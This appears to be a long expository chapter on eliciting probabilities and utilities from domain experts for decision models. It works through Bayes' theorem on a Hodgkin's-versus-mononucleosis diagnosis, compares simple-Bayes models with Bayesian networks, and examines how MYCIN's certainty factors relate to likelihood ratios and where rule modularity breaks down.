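# Eliciting Probabilities and Costs from Experts, and the Knowledge-Acquisition Bottleneck

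## The numbers a decision model needs and the bottleneck in getting them

A probabilistic decision model is a mathematical description of a choice made under uncertainty. It lists the options, the possible states of the world, the observations that bear on those states, and the outcome of each option in each state. To give advice, it also needs the probability of each state, the probability of each observation in each state, and a number for how good or bad each outcome would be. Some of these numbers come from statistics, but model builders must get many others from a domain expert, a person with practical knowledge of the field, such as an oncologist or a mechanic. Elicitation is the structured questioning that turns the expert's judgements into numbers or rules, and the person who asks the questions is the elicitor.

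Decision analysts and knowledge engineers have both done this work. Decision analysis took shape in the 1960s, and its practitioners build models for business, government and medicine, usually for one decision at a time. Knowledge engineers build expert systems, which are programs meant to match a human specialist in a narrow field. They interview experts to fill a program that will handle many cases. Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*, regard the two jobs as fundamentally similar because both involve trying to write out formally what an expert knows.

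### One diagnosis, worked through

*Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) describes a case small enough to work by hand. It comes from the team that built Pathfinder, a program that helps pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases. After examining a patient's tissue, a pathologist assigns a probability of 0.9 to mononucleosis, a benign infection, and 0.1 to Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that can look much the same. If the pathologist mistakes Hodgkin's disease for mononucleosis, treatment starts late and the patient's chance of death rises considerably. If the pathologist mistakes mononucleosis for Hodgkin's disease, the patient undergoes expensive, painful and debilitating treatment for a cancer they don't have.

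The 0.1 has a history. Before looking at the tissue the pathologist had a prior probability for each disease, and the microscope then supplied evidence. Bayes' theorem gives the rule for combining the two:

P(h | f) = P(f | h) × P(h) / Σ P(f | h′) × P(h′)

Here h is a hypothesis (a disease), f is a finding, P(h) is the prior probability, and P(f | h) is the probability of the finding in patients who have the disease. The sum in the denominator runs over all the hypotheses. Suppose that 1 in 100 such patients has Hodgkin's disease and the other 99 have mononucleosis, and that some microscopic feature appears in 55% of Hodgkin's cases and 5% of mononucleosis cases. The probability of Hodgkin's disease after seeing the feature is 0.55 × 0.01 divided by (0.55 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99), which is 0.1. The feature is 11 times as probable in Hodgkin's disease as in mononucleosis, so its likelihood ratio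 is 11, and seeing it raises the odds of Hodgkin's disease from 1:99 to 1:9.

The result depends heavily on the prior. Had the two diseases been equally common, the same feature would have brought the probability of Hodgkin's disease to 0.92. The theorem also lets a pathologist calculate the probability of the disease given the finding from how often the disease produces the finding, which Heckerman and colleagues report most physicians are more comfortable judging. This preference makes sense because how often Hodgkin's disease produces a certain kind of cell is fairly stable, whereas the probability of the disease given that cell changes with how common the rival diseases are.

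Probabilities alone do not settle what to do. The model also needs utilities, numbers for how good each outcome is to the person who decides. Let 1 stand for good health and 0 for immediate death, and suppose that a patient gives these values:

| | Pathologist diagnoses mononucleosis | Pathologist diagnoses Hodgkin's disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patient has mononucleosis | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Patient has Hodgkin's disease | 0.40 | 0.85 |

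The expected utility of a diagnosis is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. With p(dⱼ) for the probability that the patient has disease dⱼ, and u(dⱼ, dₖ) for the utility of having dⱼ while the diagnosis is dₖ, the formula is

eu(dₖ) = Σⱼ p(dⱼ) × u(dⱼ, dₖ)

and the rule is to choose the diagnosis with the highest value. A diagnosis of mononucleosis scores 0.9 × 1.00 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.940. A diagnosis of Hodgkin's disease scores 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.958. The better choice for this patient is to proceed as if it were cancer, although the odds are nine to one against it.

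Now take a patient who dreads the treatment more and puts 0.90 where the first put 0.97. The diagnosis of Hodgkin's disease falls to 0.895 and mononucleosis wins. A little algebra shows where the switch happens. Unnecessary treatment costs the first patient 0.03 and a missed cancer costs 0.45, so treatment is worthwhile once the probability of cancer exceeds 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.45), or about 0.06. For the second patient the threshold is about 0.18. A pathologist who had said 0.05 instead of 0.1 would have reversed the advice to the first patient and left the advice to the second unchanged. (In practice the options would also include waiting for clearer signs or ordering another test, and a fuller model would have them.)

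Heckerman and colleagues hold that the pathologist only provides information and that the utilities should be the patient's. They also found that Pathfinder's preferred diagnosis could change significantly when they swapped one patient's utilities for another's, so they did not let the program recommend a diagnosis. It lists the probability of each disease and suggests what to look at next.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that the rule of maximising expected utility follows from a few principles about preference. One is transitivity: anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Someone who instead prefers C to A would pay a little to swap A for C, a little more to swap C for B, and more again to swap B for A, and would end up poorer with the thing they started with. Henrion and colleagues note that many people, but not all, find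 such principles compelling. They also say that the theory describes how people should choose, not how they actually do. A decision model is meant to prescribe choices, because a model that copied the expert's unaided choices would also copy the expert's mistakes.

### How many numbers

The small case needed seven numbers: one prior (the two priors must sum to one), two probabilities for the finding, and four utilities. An expert could supply them in a few minutes. But Pathfinder covers more than 60 diseases and more than 130 features, and the count of numbers needed grows faster than the number of diseases and features.

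Suppose a model has n diseases and m findings, each either present or absent, and a patient can have any combination of diseases. There are 2ⁿ such combinations, so the expert must give 2ⁿ − 1 prior probabilities. For each combination, the expert must also give the probability of every pattern of findings, which takes another 2ᵐ − 1 numbers. The total is 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ − 1, the number needed to specify the full joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of diseases and findings. Three diseases and three findings require 63 numbers, and each further finding roughly doubles the total. Henrion and colleagues judge the general approach impractical beyond two or three hypotheses and pieces of evidence.

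Builders of the first medical programs got round this with two assumptions. One is that the patient has exactly one of the listed diseases. The other is that the findings are independent once the disease is known: if the patient has Hodgkin's disease, seeing one feature makes no difference to the chance of seeing another. Under these assumptions the probability of a whole set of findings is just the product of their separate probabilities,

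P(f₁, f₂, … fₘ | h) = P(f₁ | h) × P(f₂ | h) × … × P(fₘ | h)

and the expert need supply only one number for each pair of disease and finding, plus the priors: m × n + n − 1 in all. This is the simple-Bayes model, which Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted proposed for medical diagnosis in 1959. Less kindly, people have called it "Idiot's Bayes".

| Model | Numbers required | 10 diseases, 10 findings | 60 diseases, 130 findings |
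|---|---|---|---|
| Full joint distribution | 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ − 1 | 1,048,575 | about 1.6 × 10⁵⁷ |
| One disease at a time, findings may depend on each other | n × 2ᵐ − 1 | 10,239 | about 8 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Simple-Bayes model | m × n + n − 1 | 109 | 7,859 |

Most of the reduction comes from the independence assumption, which is often false. Heckerman and colleagues point out that in lymph nodes, assuming one disease at a time does little harm, because diseases that occur together nearly always sit in different nodes or in different parts of the same node. The independence assumption is less safe, because in certain diseases an abundance of follicles (small round clusters of cells) makes it much more likely that the channels between them are partly or completely destroyed. A model that treats these two findings as independent counts some of the same evidence twice.

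The worked case shows how large the error can be. Suppose a second feature appears exactly when the first does. It adds no information, so the probability of Hodgkin's disease should stay at 0.1. The simple-Bayes model instead multiplies the odds by eleven again, from 1:9 to 11:9, and gives a probability of 0.55.

### Bayesian networks and influence diagrams

A Bayesian network (called a belief network in older texts) lets the builder choose which dependencies to keep. It is a graph in which each variable is a node and arrows run into it from its parents, usually its causes. Each variable has a conditional probability table with one probability distribution for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the matching entries from each table gives the probability of any complete assignment of values to the variables, so the network defines the full joint distribution without anyone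 having to write it out.

Henrion and colleagues give an example in which a cat can bring on an allergy attack, and an allergy attack or a cold can cause sneezing. The full joint distribution over these four yes-or-no variables has 15 free numbers. The network requires only eight: one for the cat, one for the cold, two for the allergy attack (with and without a cat) and four for sneezing (one for each combination of cold and allergy). The other seven are unnecessary because some arrows are missing. For instance, there is no arrow from the cat to the sneeze, which means assuming that cats cause sneezing only through allergy. Leaving out an arrow is therefore a judgement that the elicitor has to get from the expert as carefully as any number. The network also reproduces a familiar pattern of reasoning. Sneezing makes a cold more probable, and seeing a cat then makes it less probable again,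 because the allergy accounts for the sneezing.

Both earlier models are special cases of such a network. If every pair of variables has an arrow between them, the network has no independence assumptions and is as large as the full joint distribution. If the only arrows run from a single disease node to each finding, it is the simple-Bayes model. Most useful networks lie between the two. Heckerman and Nathwani, in *Toward Normative Expert Systems Part II*, used one to represent the dependencies among lymph-node features that the first probabilistic Pathfinder had ignored. The version with these dependencies held more than 14,000 probabilities.

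The number of probabilities a network needs depends mainly on how many parents its variables have. A yes-or-no variable with k yes-or-no parents needs 2ᵏ numbers, so two parents require four numbers and ten require 1,024. In QMR-BN, a network for general internal medicine, about 40,000 connections link almost 600 diseases to about 4,000 findings, so each finding has an average of ten parents. Full tables would have needed at least four million entries. The network's builders instead assumed that each disease acts separately on a finding, which reduced the requirement to one strength per connection and a few thousand other numbers.

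An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with decisions and a utility added. In an example from Henrion and colleagues, a patient with heart disease must decide whether to have an angiogram (an imaging test of the arteries) and then whether to have bypass surgery. Ovals represent uncertain quantities, such as the extent of the disease, a heart attack, or the years of life remaining. Rectangles represent the two decisions, and an arrow into a rectangle shows what the patient will know when making that decision. A diamond represents the patient's utility, which depends on quality of life, length of life and cost. The lymph-node problem has the same form, with one uncertain disease, one decision (the diagnosis) and one utility. Even this smaller diagram needs a utility value for every pairing of actual disease and diagnosis, so 60 diseases require 3,600 values.

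The textbook chapter *Knowledge Engineering with Bayesian Networks* divides the job of building a model into six questions: what the variables and their possible values are, how the graph connects them, what the probabilities are, and, for a model that includes decisions, what actions are available, what the utility depends on, and what the preferences are. Only two of these, the probabilities and the preferences, have numerical answers. The other four determine the model's structure, and decision analysts often maintain that getting the structure right matters more than having precise numbers.

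### Why data leave gaps

Counting cases instead of asking experts works for some entries but fails for others. There are several reasons, the most obvious being that some events are too rare. Some of Pathfinder's probabilities are of the order of one in a million, so a hospital would need about ten million relevant cases to see such an event ten times. Heckerman and colleagues concluded that the experiments needed to measure their probabilities would take far too much time and money. Counting also works poorly for a table with many parents, even when each variable is common, because the cases are spread over so many combinations that most rows have few or none.

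Often nobody has recorded the variable that the model needs. *Knowledge Engineering with Bayesian Networks* gives the example of a medical textbook, which may report that 80% of tuberculosis patients have a cough but not how many people without tuberculosis have one. Bayes' theorem needs both. Published data are also selective, because people publish what interests them. Different authors may also use the same term to mean different things. When the Pathfinder team asked lymph-node experts what they meant by "rare" for one kind of cell, one said one to five cells in any four square centimetres of tissue, and another said one to ten. A count of past reports containing the word "rare" would have combined these two meanings.

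New situations may have little data. Pathfinder's list of diseases included the early phase of AIDS, which doctors had first described only two years before the project began in 1983, so there could not have been a long run of cases. Old data may also come from a different population or from before a change in treatment, so an expert still has to judge how far they apply.

A model can use the expert's answers because a probability can be understood as a person's degree of belief, given what that person knows. This is the subjective or Bayesian view. On the frequency view, a probability is the share of cases in a long series in which an event happens, so an event that belongs to no series has no probability. Henrion and colleagues give the example of whether anyone would discover a room-temperature superconductor before the year 2000, a question to which a subjectivist will assign a probability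 but a frequentist will not. Both kinds of probability obey the same mathematics, and Bayes' theorem can be used to revise the expert's number as cases accumulate, until in the long run the data outweigh the original opinion.

Experts object, reasonably, that they do not know the probability. Subjectivists answer that a probability expresses how much the expert knows, not a hidden fact, so an expert who knows little can give a number far from 0 and 1. This resolves the objection in principle, but it does not make the number accurate. An expert can be sincere, obey every rule of probability, and still be badly wrong about how often things happen, and a model that uses such numbers will be wrong too.

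### The bottleneck

Researchers knew that getting knowledge out of experts was difficult before anyone asked experts for thousands of probabilities. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed a decade of expert systems from his group at Stanford University, which stored their knowledge as if-then rules. PUFF, for example, diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests. One of its rules is roughly that if the patient has at least mild obstruction of the airways, at least a mild defect in gas exchange, and lung volumes that exceed the predicted values by stated margins, then there is strong evidence (0.9) of emphysema. The 0.9 is a certainty factor, which measures how much the conditions raise belief in the conclusion.

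Feigenbaum's central claim was that such programs perform well mainly because of the knowledge in them and only secondarily because of their method of reasoning. If so, progress depends on how fast knowledge can be added. He made this point while explaining the origins of META-DENDRAL, a program that worked out rules of chemical analysis directly from laboratory data. His group wrote it partly because they had come to see the acquisition of domain knowledge as "the bottleneck problem in the building of applications-oriented intelligent agents". The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck is the slowness and cost of getting expert knowledge into a program, which limit how large or how good the program can be.

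His explanation was that much of an expert's knowledge is private. Experts are willing to share it but cannot, because they are not aware of everything they know. It comes out when someone patiently takes them through many specific problems. PUFF's 55 rules appeared in no medical textbook. The engineers drew them from one specialist by working through 100 selected cases, and the gaps and wrong diagnoses this revealed sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated the specialist.

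PUFF also suggests that acquiring knowledge from an expert can be fairly quick. It took less than 50 hours of the specialist's time, and on 150 fresh cases the program agreed with the specialist roughly 90 to 100% of the time, depending on the type of disease and how strictly matches were counted. But the task was narrow, the expert was cooperative, and the group had already built the software for another program. Larger systems took much more work. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, describe R1, which configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation. Its first tested version had about 750 rules, and turning that into the working product took more than 50 person-years. Of some 2,500 rules its builders added, a little under half refined knowledge the program already had in some form. Most of the others covered new types of machine or widened the task.

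The reasons Bobrow and colleagues give for this have little to do with rules as such. The best experts are the people their employers can least spare. Most of what they know is missing from textbooks, which teach the fundamentals but leave out the messy details of real problems. Builders cannot collect this knowledge all at once, because only hard cases reveal what is missing, and a hard case may force them to reorganise what they already have. Sometimes the knowledge is spread among several people. Anyone who builds any kind of model by hand from expert knowledge meets the same obstacles, but they do not account for all the work. In the Dipmeter Advisor, a program for interpreting measurements from oil wells, the user interface made up 42% of the code and the knowledge base 22%.

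According to *Knowledge Engineering with Bayesian Networks*, researchers in the 1980s and early 1990s worked mainly on algorithms that would make calculations with Bayesian networks feasible. Once these existed, it became clear that the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck had returned, and researchers turned to learning networks automatically from data. Very little work, however, went into automating the choice of decisions and utilities.

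Probabilistic models also require work that rule bases do not. A rule-based program can run with only the rules that the expert thinks of, whether there are 55 or 500. A probability table needs an entry in every row, including rows for combinations that the expert has never seen, and the entries must be consistent. For each disease, for example, the probabilities of a test's possible results must sum to one. The expert must also distinguish between quantities that people lump together in ordinary speech, such as one in a thousand and one in a million, whereas rules are closer to what specialists tell their students.

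How much of this burden a rule-based system avoids is open to dispute. Henrion and colleagues argue that every method of reasoning under uncertainty requires assumptions about prior beliefs and independence, and that methods that don't elicit them from the expert make them implicitly. But implicit assumptions take up none of the expert's time, which was what the builders of these systems were short of.

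## Why early expert systems used rules and certainty factors

The first computer programs for medical diagnosis, built in the 1960s and early 1970s, were probabilistic. They used the simple-Bayes model, and some of them did better than doctors. Heckerman and colleagues list such programs for heart disease, acute kidney failure and acute abdominal pain.

Anthony Gorry and Octo Barnett's 1968 program for congenital heart disease also chose which test to do next. For each remaining test, it revised the probabilities under each possible result and calculated how much the test would improve the eventual diagnosis on average. It then subtracted the cost of the test, recommended the test with the largest net gain, and stopped when no test was worth its cost. Looking only one test ahead can miss tests that are worth doing together but not alone, but Gorry and Barnett found that this shortcut did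 little harm to the program's accuracy. *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer* (1999), a commentary on their paper, calls the study pioneering and lists questions it raised that were still largely open thirty years later, including how best to store medical knowledge.

F. T. de Dombal's team wrote a program that used a crude model to diagnose acute abdominal pain, a routine task for specialists. Henrion and colleagues report that it averaged over 90% correct diagnoses, against 65 to 80% for expert physicians. Critics soon objected that such small domains did not reflect realistic clinical situations.

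Even so, enthusiasm faded in the early 1970s. Henrion and colleagues suggest that this was partly because many of the programs were awkward to use and their builders paid little attention to how doctors worked, problems unrelated to probability.

### The objections of the 1970s

Gorry became one of the critics of formal decision-theory models, and his criticism carried weight because he had built such models himself. In *Computer-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making* (1973), he reported on experience with them, noted their limitations, and argued that complex clinical problems needed new approaches. Szolovits and Pauker, in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, count his rejection of flowcharts and probabilistic methods among the events that opened the way for artificial intelligence in medicine. They were more moderate themselves. In a 1978 review of the new programs,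 they wanted yes-or-no rules to narrow a case down and probabilities to compare the remaining hypotheses.

Adams wrote in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (1976) that the main practical limit on Bayes' theorem was the lack of data for estimating its probabilities. Even with the independence assumption, most realistic problems needed an unmanageable number of estimates. Some researchers had therefore asked experienced physicians for them, but Adams thought most physicians were not used to thinking about disease and evidence in terms of probability ratios, and would more willingly say whether a finding counted for or against a disease and then rate its strength from 0 to 10.

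Critics also complained that the independence assumption was false, and they had experimental evidence. Heckerman and colleagues describe a group that added features to a simple-Bayes program and found that its accuracy fell significantly. The group traced the drop to features that were not independent. Another group found that the assumption could be unrealistic in small domains too.

The obvious remedy was a model that allowed for dependence and for several diseases at once, but applying Bayes' theorem to such a model meant summing over every combination of diseases. Researchers had no general way around this in the 1970s, because the algorithms that made Bayesian networks practical came later. The simple-Bayes calculation is trivial, so this was an objection only to the more complex model.

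The last complaint was about the language experts used. MYCIN was a Stanford University program that advised doctors on bacterial infections. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by its builders in the 1984 book about the program edited by Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe, reports that its two medical experts, Cohen and Axline, did not offer probabilities. They said that a set of observations "suggests" a conclusion or "lends credence to" it. Some critics were much harsher. In *Heuristic Methods for Imposing Structure on Ill-Structured Problems*, Harry Pople, who helped build the diagnostic program INTERNIST, approvingly quoted the physician Alvan Feinstein's attack on "Bayesian and decision-analytic fantasies". Feinstein wanted researchers to study how clinicians actually reach their judgements and to turn those methods into algorithms.

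### How MYCIN's certainty factors work

An earlier Stanford program, DENDRAL, had used rules with no uncertainty. Medical rules were less clear-cut, so the MYCIN team first planned to give each one a probabilistic weight between 0 and 1. Shortliffe, then a doctoral student, spent months reading statistics and the philosophy of science to find out what such weights could mean. He and Buchanan ended up with the certainty factor, which PUFF's rules also use. It runs from -1 to 1, and a negative value means that a rule's conditions lower belief in its conclusion.

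The definition starts from probabilities. If P(h) is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence and P(h | e) the probability after it, evidence in favour has the strength

(P(h | e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

A certainty factor is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. If a patient's chance of having an infection rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the doubt falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the factor is 0.5. In practice, the elicitor asked how strongly the conditions supported the conclusion, and the expert named a figure without calculating it.

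The program then used the factors in four steps.

1. It found the certainty of each condition in a rule, either from the doctor's answer or from other rules, and took the lowest as the certainty of all the conditions together.
2. If that value was 0.2 or less, it dropped the rule, so as not to pursue weak leads and ask the doctor needless questions.
3. It multiplied the value by the rule's own factor.
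4. If another rule had already supported the same conclusion, it combined the two results. For two positive factors x and y the formula is x + y − xy.

If one rule supports an organism with a factor of 0.8, another supports it with 0.5, and all the conditions are certain, the combined factor is 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.9. This follows from the definition, since the first rule removes 80% of the doubt and the second removes half of the remaining 20%. The order of the rules does not matter, and the total can approach 1 but not exceed it. If the weakest condition of the first rule had a certainty of 0.7, that rule would contribute 0.56, and the total would be 0.78.

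Evidence against a hypothesis caused trouble. MYCIN originally kept separate totals for and against and subtracted one from the other. Eight or nine supporting rules could bring the total for a hypothesis to 0.999, and a single contrary rule with a factor of 0.8 would then reduce it to 0.199. That is below the cutoff, so one piece of evidence could cancel any number of others. In about 1977 Bill van Melle, a member of the team, changed the formula for factors of opposite sign to

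(x + y) / (1 − min(|x|, |y|))

and the same case now gives about 0.99.

The meaning of an expert's number was less clear than these formulas suggest. The MYCIN team admit that a factor of 0.2 could mean that the conditions raised the probability by a fairly definite amount, or that the rule's author was only 20% sure of any connection. Some factors also reflected how dangerous an organism was. The distribution of factors in the finished program peaked at 0.8 and 0.2, and the team suspected that experts chose 0.8 because it seemed less binding than 0.9.

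### PROSPECTOR and INTERNIST

PROSPECTOR, a program from the research institute SRI that helped geologists find mineral deposits, followed probability theory more closely. The expert gave each proposition a prior probability and each rule two likelihood ratios, one to multiply the odds of the conclusion when the evidence was present and one for when it was absent. But the expert gave more numbers than probability theory allows to be chosen independently. Suppose a geologist gives a deposit a prior of 0.1, and says that a certain rock multiplies its odds by 10 when present and by 0.5 when absent. The probability is then 0.53 with the rock and 0.05 without it, and these average to 0.1 only if the rock occurs at 10% of sites. A geologist who says the rock occurs at 30% of sites has contradicted the other three answers. PROSPECTOR needed special updating rules to handle such conflicts, and Henrion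 and colleagues note that these rules were not exactly consistent with probability theory.

INTERNIST, later renamed QMR, covered general internal medicine, the same field as the QMR-BN network. Its builders gave each link between a disease and a finding two scores. The evoking strength measured how closely the finding was tied to the disease, and the frequency measured how often patients with the disease had the finding. Each finding also had an import score, which was low if a trivial illness such as a cold could easily cause the finding. The program used these scores to rank the diseases. The frequency is close to the probability of a finding given a disease, which a simple-Bayes model also needs, but unlike that model, INTERNIST allowed for several diseases at once. Its scoring formula was not derived from probability theory.

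### How much the missing numbers mattered

MYCIN's developers chose certainty factors partly because numerical data were scarce. In January 1976 Shortliffe wrote a long memo that set out five alternative models and argued for careful consideration of one that used prior probabilities as well as certainty factors. The team never built it, partly for lack of time but mainly because MYCIN was already making excellent decisions and they saw no need. Some of them also preferred a scheme that required one number per rule from the expert to a sounder one that required two or more.

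But certainty factors are also numbers that someone has to supply, and about 440 of MYCIN's roughly 500 rules had them. Doyle (1983), in *Methodological Simplicity in Expert System Construction*, reports that experts would quickly give the if-then part of a rule, then try to avoid attaching a number such as 0.8. The same expert might also give a different number on another day, or after a different series of questions. Jan Aikins, a member of the MYCIN team, had similar worries in 1976. She wrote that specialists on the East Coast would probably reject the factors that Stanford's specialists had agreed on, and that finding the "right" factor took time away from adding medical knowledge.

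INTERNIST fits even less well with the idea that builders gave up probability to avoid supplying numbers. If it had roughly as many links as QMR-BN, which had 40,000, with two scores for each, its builders must have made tens of thousands of numerical judgements. The project was in its eighteenth year by 1992.

Rules spared experts from filling in every cell of a probability table, because the program treats each missing rule as no change in belief. This saves a lot of work, but it does not depend on certainty factors. A probabilistic model can do the same by giving every unremarkable pair a likelihood ratio of 1. The saving therefore helps explain why builders rejected large probability tables, but it is a weaker explanation of why so many preferred certainty factors to a probabilistic scheme that required as few questions. Part of the reason may be that, as Henrion and colleagues say, many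 of these researchers had little exposure to probability and decision theory, or little interest in them. Another part is that rules had other advantages.

### The case for rules

The most important reason for using rules was modularity, the ability to add, remove or correct one rule without changing the others. This suits the way experts reveal what they know, because a specialist who sees the program make a wrong diagnosis can often say what it overlooked, and the elicitor can quickly add that as a new rule. If the model's numbers all depended on each other, the elicitor would have to revise the whole model.

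Rules also make it easy to explain a conclusion. The program can list the rules that led to it, each in words a doctor might use, and the doctor can pick out the one to dispute. Doyle considers this essential to building the program as well as using it, because experts can correct only what they can follow. A simple-Bayes program has nothing comparable to show except a long product of probabilities. (Doyle was not satisfied with the explanations that rules with certainty factors gave either, since they accounted for numbers with more numbers.)

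MYCIN's experts also never had to state priors. Good data on how common each infection was were hard to find, and the figures differ between hospitals. The team argued that when many organisms compete and nothing else is known, the prior for each is small, so leaving it out does little harm. The definition of the certainty factor partly supports this argument. If evidence raises the probability of an organism from 0.01 to 0.50, the factor is 0.495, almost the same as the final probability. The argument fails for yes-or-no questions, where one of the two answers must have a prior of at least 0.5, and the team concede that MYCIN used the same model for those.

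Above all, the program worked. Adams, who had more theoretical objections than most, accepted that MYCIN's success stood in spite of them.

### Certainty factors as likelihood ratios

The original definition makes the certainty factor depend on how common the disease is, which is a problem for elicitation. For example, a finding may be five times as probable in patients with a disease as in patients without it. Where half the patients have the disease, the finding raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.83, and the certainty factor is 0.67. Where 1 patient in 100 has it, the probability rises from 0.01 to 0.048, and the factor is 0.04. The finding is equally informative in both places, but a rule has only one number, so that number either is wrong in most places or does not follow the definition.

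David Heckerman, of the Pathfinder team, proposed another meaning in 1986. If L is the likelihood ratio of the evidence, the certainty factor is

CF = (L − 1) / L when L is at least 1, and CF = L − 1 when L is less than 1.

| Likelihood ratio L | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty factor | -0.9 | -0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 |

Under the new definition, a finding in favour with likelihood ratio L has a certainty factor (CF) of 1 − 1/L. Two findings with ratios of 5 and 2 therefore have certainty factors of 0.8 and 0.5, which MYCIN combines into 0.9. Bayes' theorem multiplies the ratios of independent findings, which gives 10, and the certainty factor for 10 is also 0.9. The two methods agree exactly for any two independent findings in favour, because MYCIN's formula is equivalent to multiplying the values of 1 − CF, and so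 to multiplying the likelihood ratios.

Van Melle's revised formula for combining conflicting evidence also agrees with Bayes' theorem. Likelihood ratios of 5 and 0.5 correspond to certainty factors of 0.8 and -0.5. His formula combines these into 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, which is the factor for a ratio of 2.5, the product of the two ratios. He had made the change to stop single contrary findings from outweighing the rest. Adams had already shown in 1976 that much of the MYCIN model followed from probability theory with an independence assumption, so its inventors could have derived those parts instead of postulating them.

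This result helps MYCIN by giving the expert's number a definite meaning that does not change from hospital to hospital. The elicitor can also ask a better question, namely how many times more often the finding occurs in patients who have the disease than in patients who don't. But the result also shows that the scheme makes the assumptions its builders had hoped to avoid.

MYCIN ranked organisms by their certainty factors, which is guaranteed to give the right order only if the organisms were all equally common to start with. A combined factor of 0.9 stands for a likelihood ratio of 10, which raises a disease with a prior of 0.5 to a probability of 0.91, but one with a prior of 0.01 only to 0.09. Adams gives an example using the original definition of the factor. One hypothesis rises from a probability of 0.8 to 0.9 and has a factor of 0.5, while another rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and has a factor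 of 0.75. The program ranks the second hypothesis first, although it is still less probable.

In medicine the distortion can be large, because some diseases are thousands of times more common than others. Henrion and colleagues point out that physicians usually know roughly how common a disease is, even if they cannot give a precise figure, so a program that never asks them leaves out knowledge they have. MYCIN was partly protected because it recommended drugs to cover a group of leading organisms. Its builders agree that there would be reason to doubt the model if the program had needed to pick the single best diagnosis.

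Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the findings are independent both among patients with the disease and among patients without it. MYCIN therefore counts overlapping evidence twice, like the simple-Bayes model. If the second finding in the example occurs exactly when the first one does, the correct total is 0.8, but MYCIN still reports 0.9. Similarly, ten rules with factors of 0.2 give a total of 0.89, which is right for ten separate clues, but the total should be 0.2 if all ten rules describe the same clue.

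The original definition is even more restrictive, because it limits which certainty factors can be assigned together. Adams gives an example in which 1 patient in 11 has a disease and two findings are independent both among patients with the disease and in the whole population. A first finding with a certainty factor of 0.7 multiplies the probability of disease by 8, to 8/11. The second can then multiply it by at most 11/8, since a probability cannot exceed 1, so its certainty factor can be no more than about 0.04. MYCIN let a rule writer give both findings 0.7, which under these assumptions would imply a probability of nearly 6.

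The way an expert phrased a rule could also change the answer. MYCIN did not allow a rule of the form "if A or B or C, then D", so its developers split such a rule into three. If an expert would have given the single rule a certainty factor of 0.4, and gave each of the three rules 0.4, the program would reach 0.78 for a patient with A, B and C. The team knew of the discrepancy but did not correct it because it never seemed to matter in practice.

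When one rule's conclusion is a premise of another, MYCIN multiplies the certainties. Adams found no natural assumptions under which this is correct, given the original definition of certainty factors. He thought MYCIN had avoided the consequences because its reasoning chains were short and its hypotheses simple, and he expected that the model could not do as well in many other fields.

### Where modularity fails

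Logical rules are modular. If a rule states that every square has four sides, anyone who learns that a figure is a square may conclude that it has four sides, regardless of how they know it is a square or what else is true of it. Nothing learned later can overturn the conclusion. Uncertain rules are not modular in this way, because new facts can weaken a conclusion that was reasonable before.

Peritonitis, an inflammation of the lining of the abdomen, can be caused by a burst appendix or a perforated stomach ulcer. An expert would accept the rules that peritonitis is some evidence (0.5, say) of appendicitis and that a perforated ulcer is strong evidence (0.9) of peritonitis. If an examination points to peritonitis with a certainty of 0.8, a program using these rules gives appendicitis a certainty of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. If a scan then shows a perforated ulcer, the doctor becomes less worried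 about the appendix, because the ulcer accounts for the peritonitis. But the program raises the certainty of peritonitis from 0.8 to 0.98, which raises the certainty of appendicitis to 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49.

Neither rule is false, and no better choice of positive certainty factors would fix the problem. How peritonitis should affect belief in appendicitis depends on why the doctor believes the patient has peritonitis, and a rule that uses only its own conditions cannot take this into account. A Bayesian network handles the case without any special provision. Its arrows run from the ulcer and the appendicitis to the peritonitis, and Bayes' theorem lowers the probability of one cause when evidence for the other appears, as with the cat and the cold. Henrion and colleagues call the belief that uncertain rules are modular a dangerous myth. They argue that rules restrict the kinds of dependence a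 builder can represent as severely as the simple-Bayes model does, but less visibly.

MYCIN's builders had come across the problem themselves in 1976. Victor Yu, a physician writing the meningitis rules, wanted many small clinical signs to add up, so he gave them factors such as 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 and adjusted these until they worked with the program's combining formula and its 0.2 cutoff. After that he kept to his scale, and when the program went wrong he looked for missing information instead of changing the numbers. Bill Clancey, then a student on the project, argued that in this low range small changes to a factor determined whether other rules applied at all, so anyone who tuned one rule to improve the program's behaviour was no longer treating it as an independent piece of knowledge. He also doubted that Yu or anyone else could weigh a fact without regard to its context, since two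 signs that were each slightly suggestive might make no sense together. Aikins wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without damaging Yu's.

Yu could have combined the small signs into larger rules, each describing a combination that made medical sense. He thought that this would take far more rules and that he would not be sure he had covered every case. The same growth in combinations makes a full probability table impractical.

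Doyle proposed dropping the numbers and listing exceptions instead. He argued that an expert gives a rule a factor of 0.3 because they know of many cases where it fails. In his view, the elicitor should draw these out by running the program on test problems until the rule reads "usually, if A, then C, unless B". Doyle thought this would take no more work in the end, because anyone who improves a numerical rule base has to go through the same cases. The exception is easy to state for peritonitis, which suggests appendicitis unless something else explains it. But each of the other explanations needs its own entry, and whoever later adds a rule about a new cause of peritonitis must remember to update the appendicitis rule.

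## Asking an expert for a single probability

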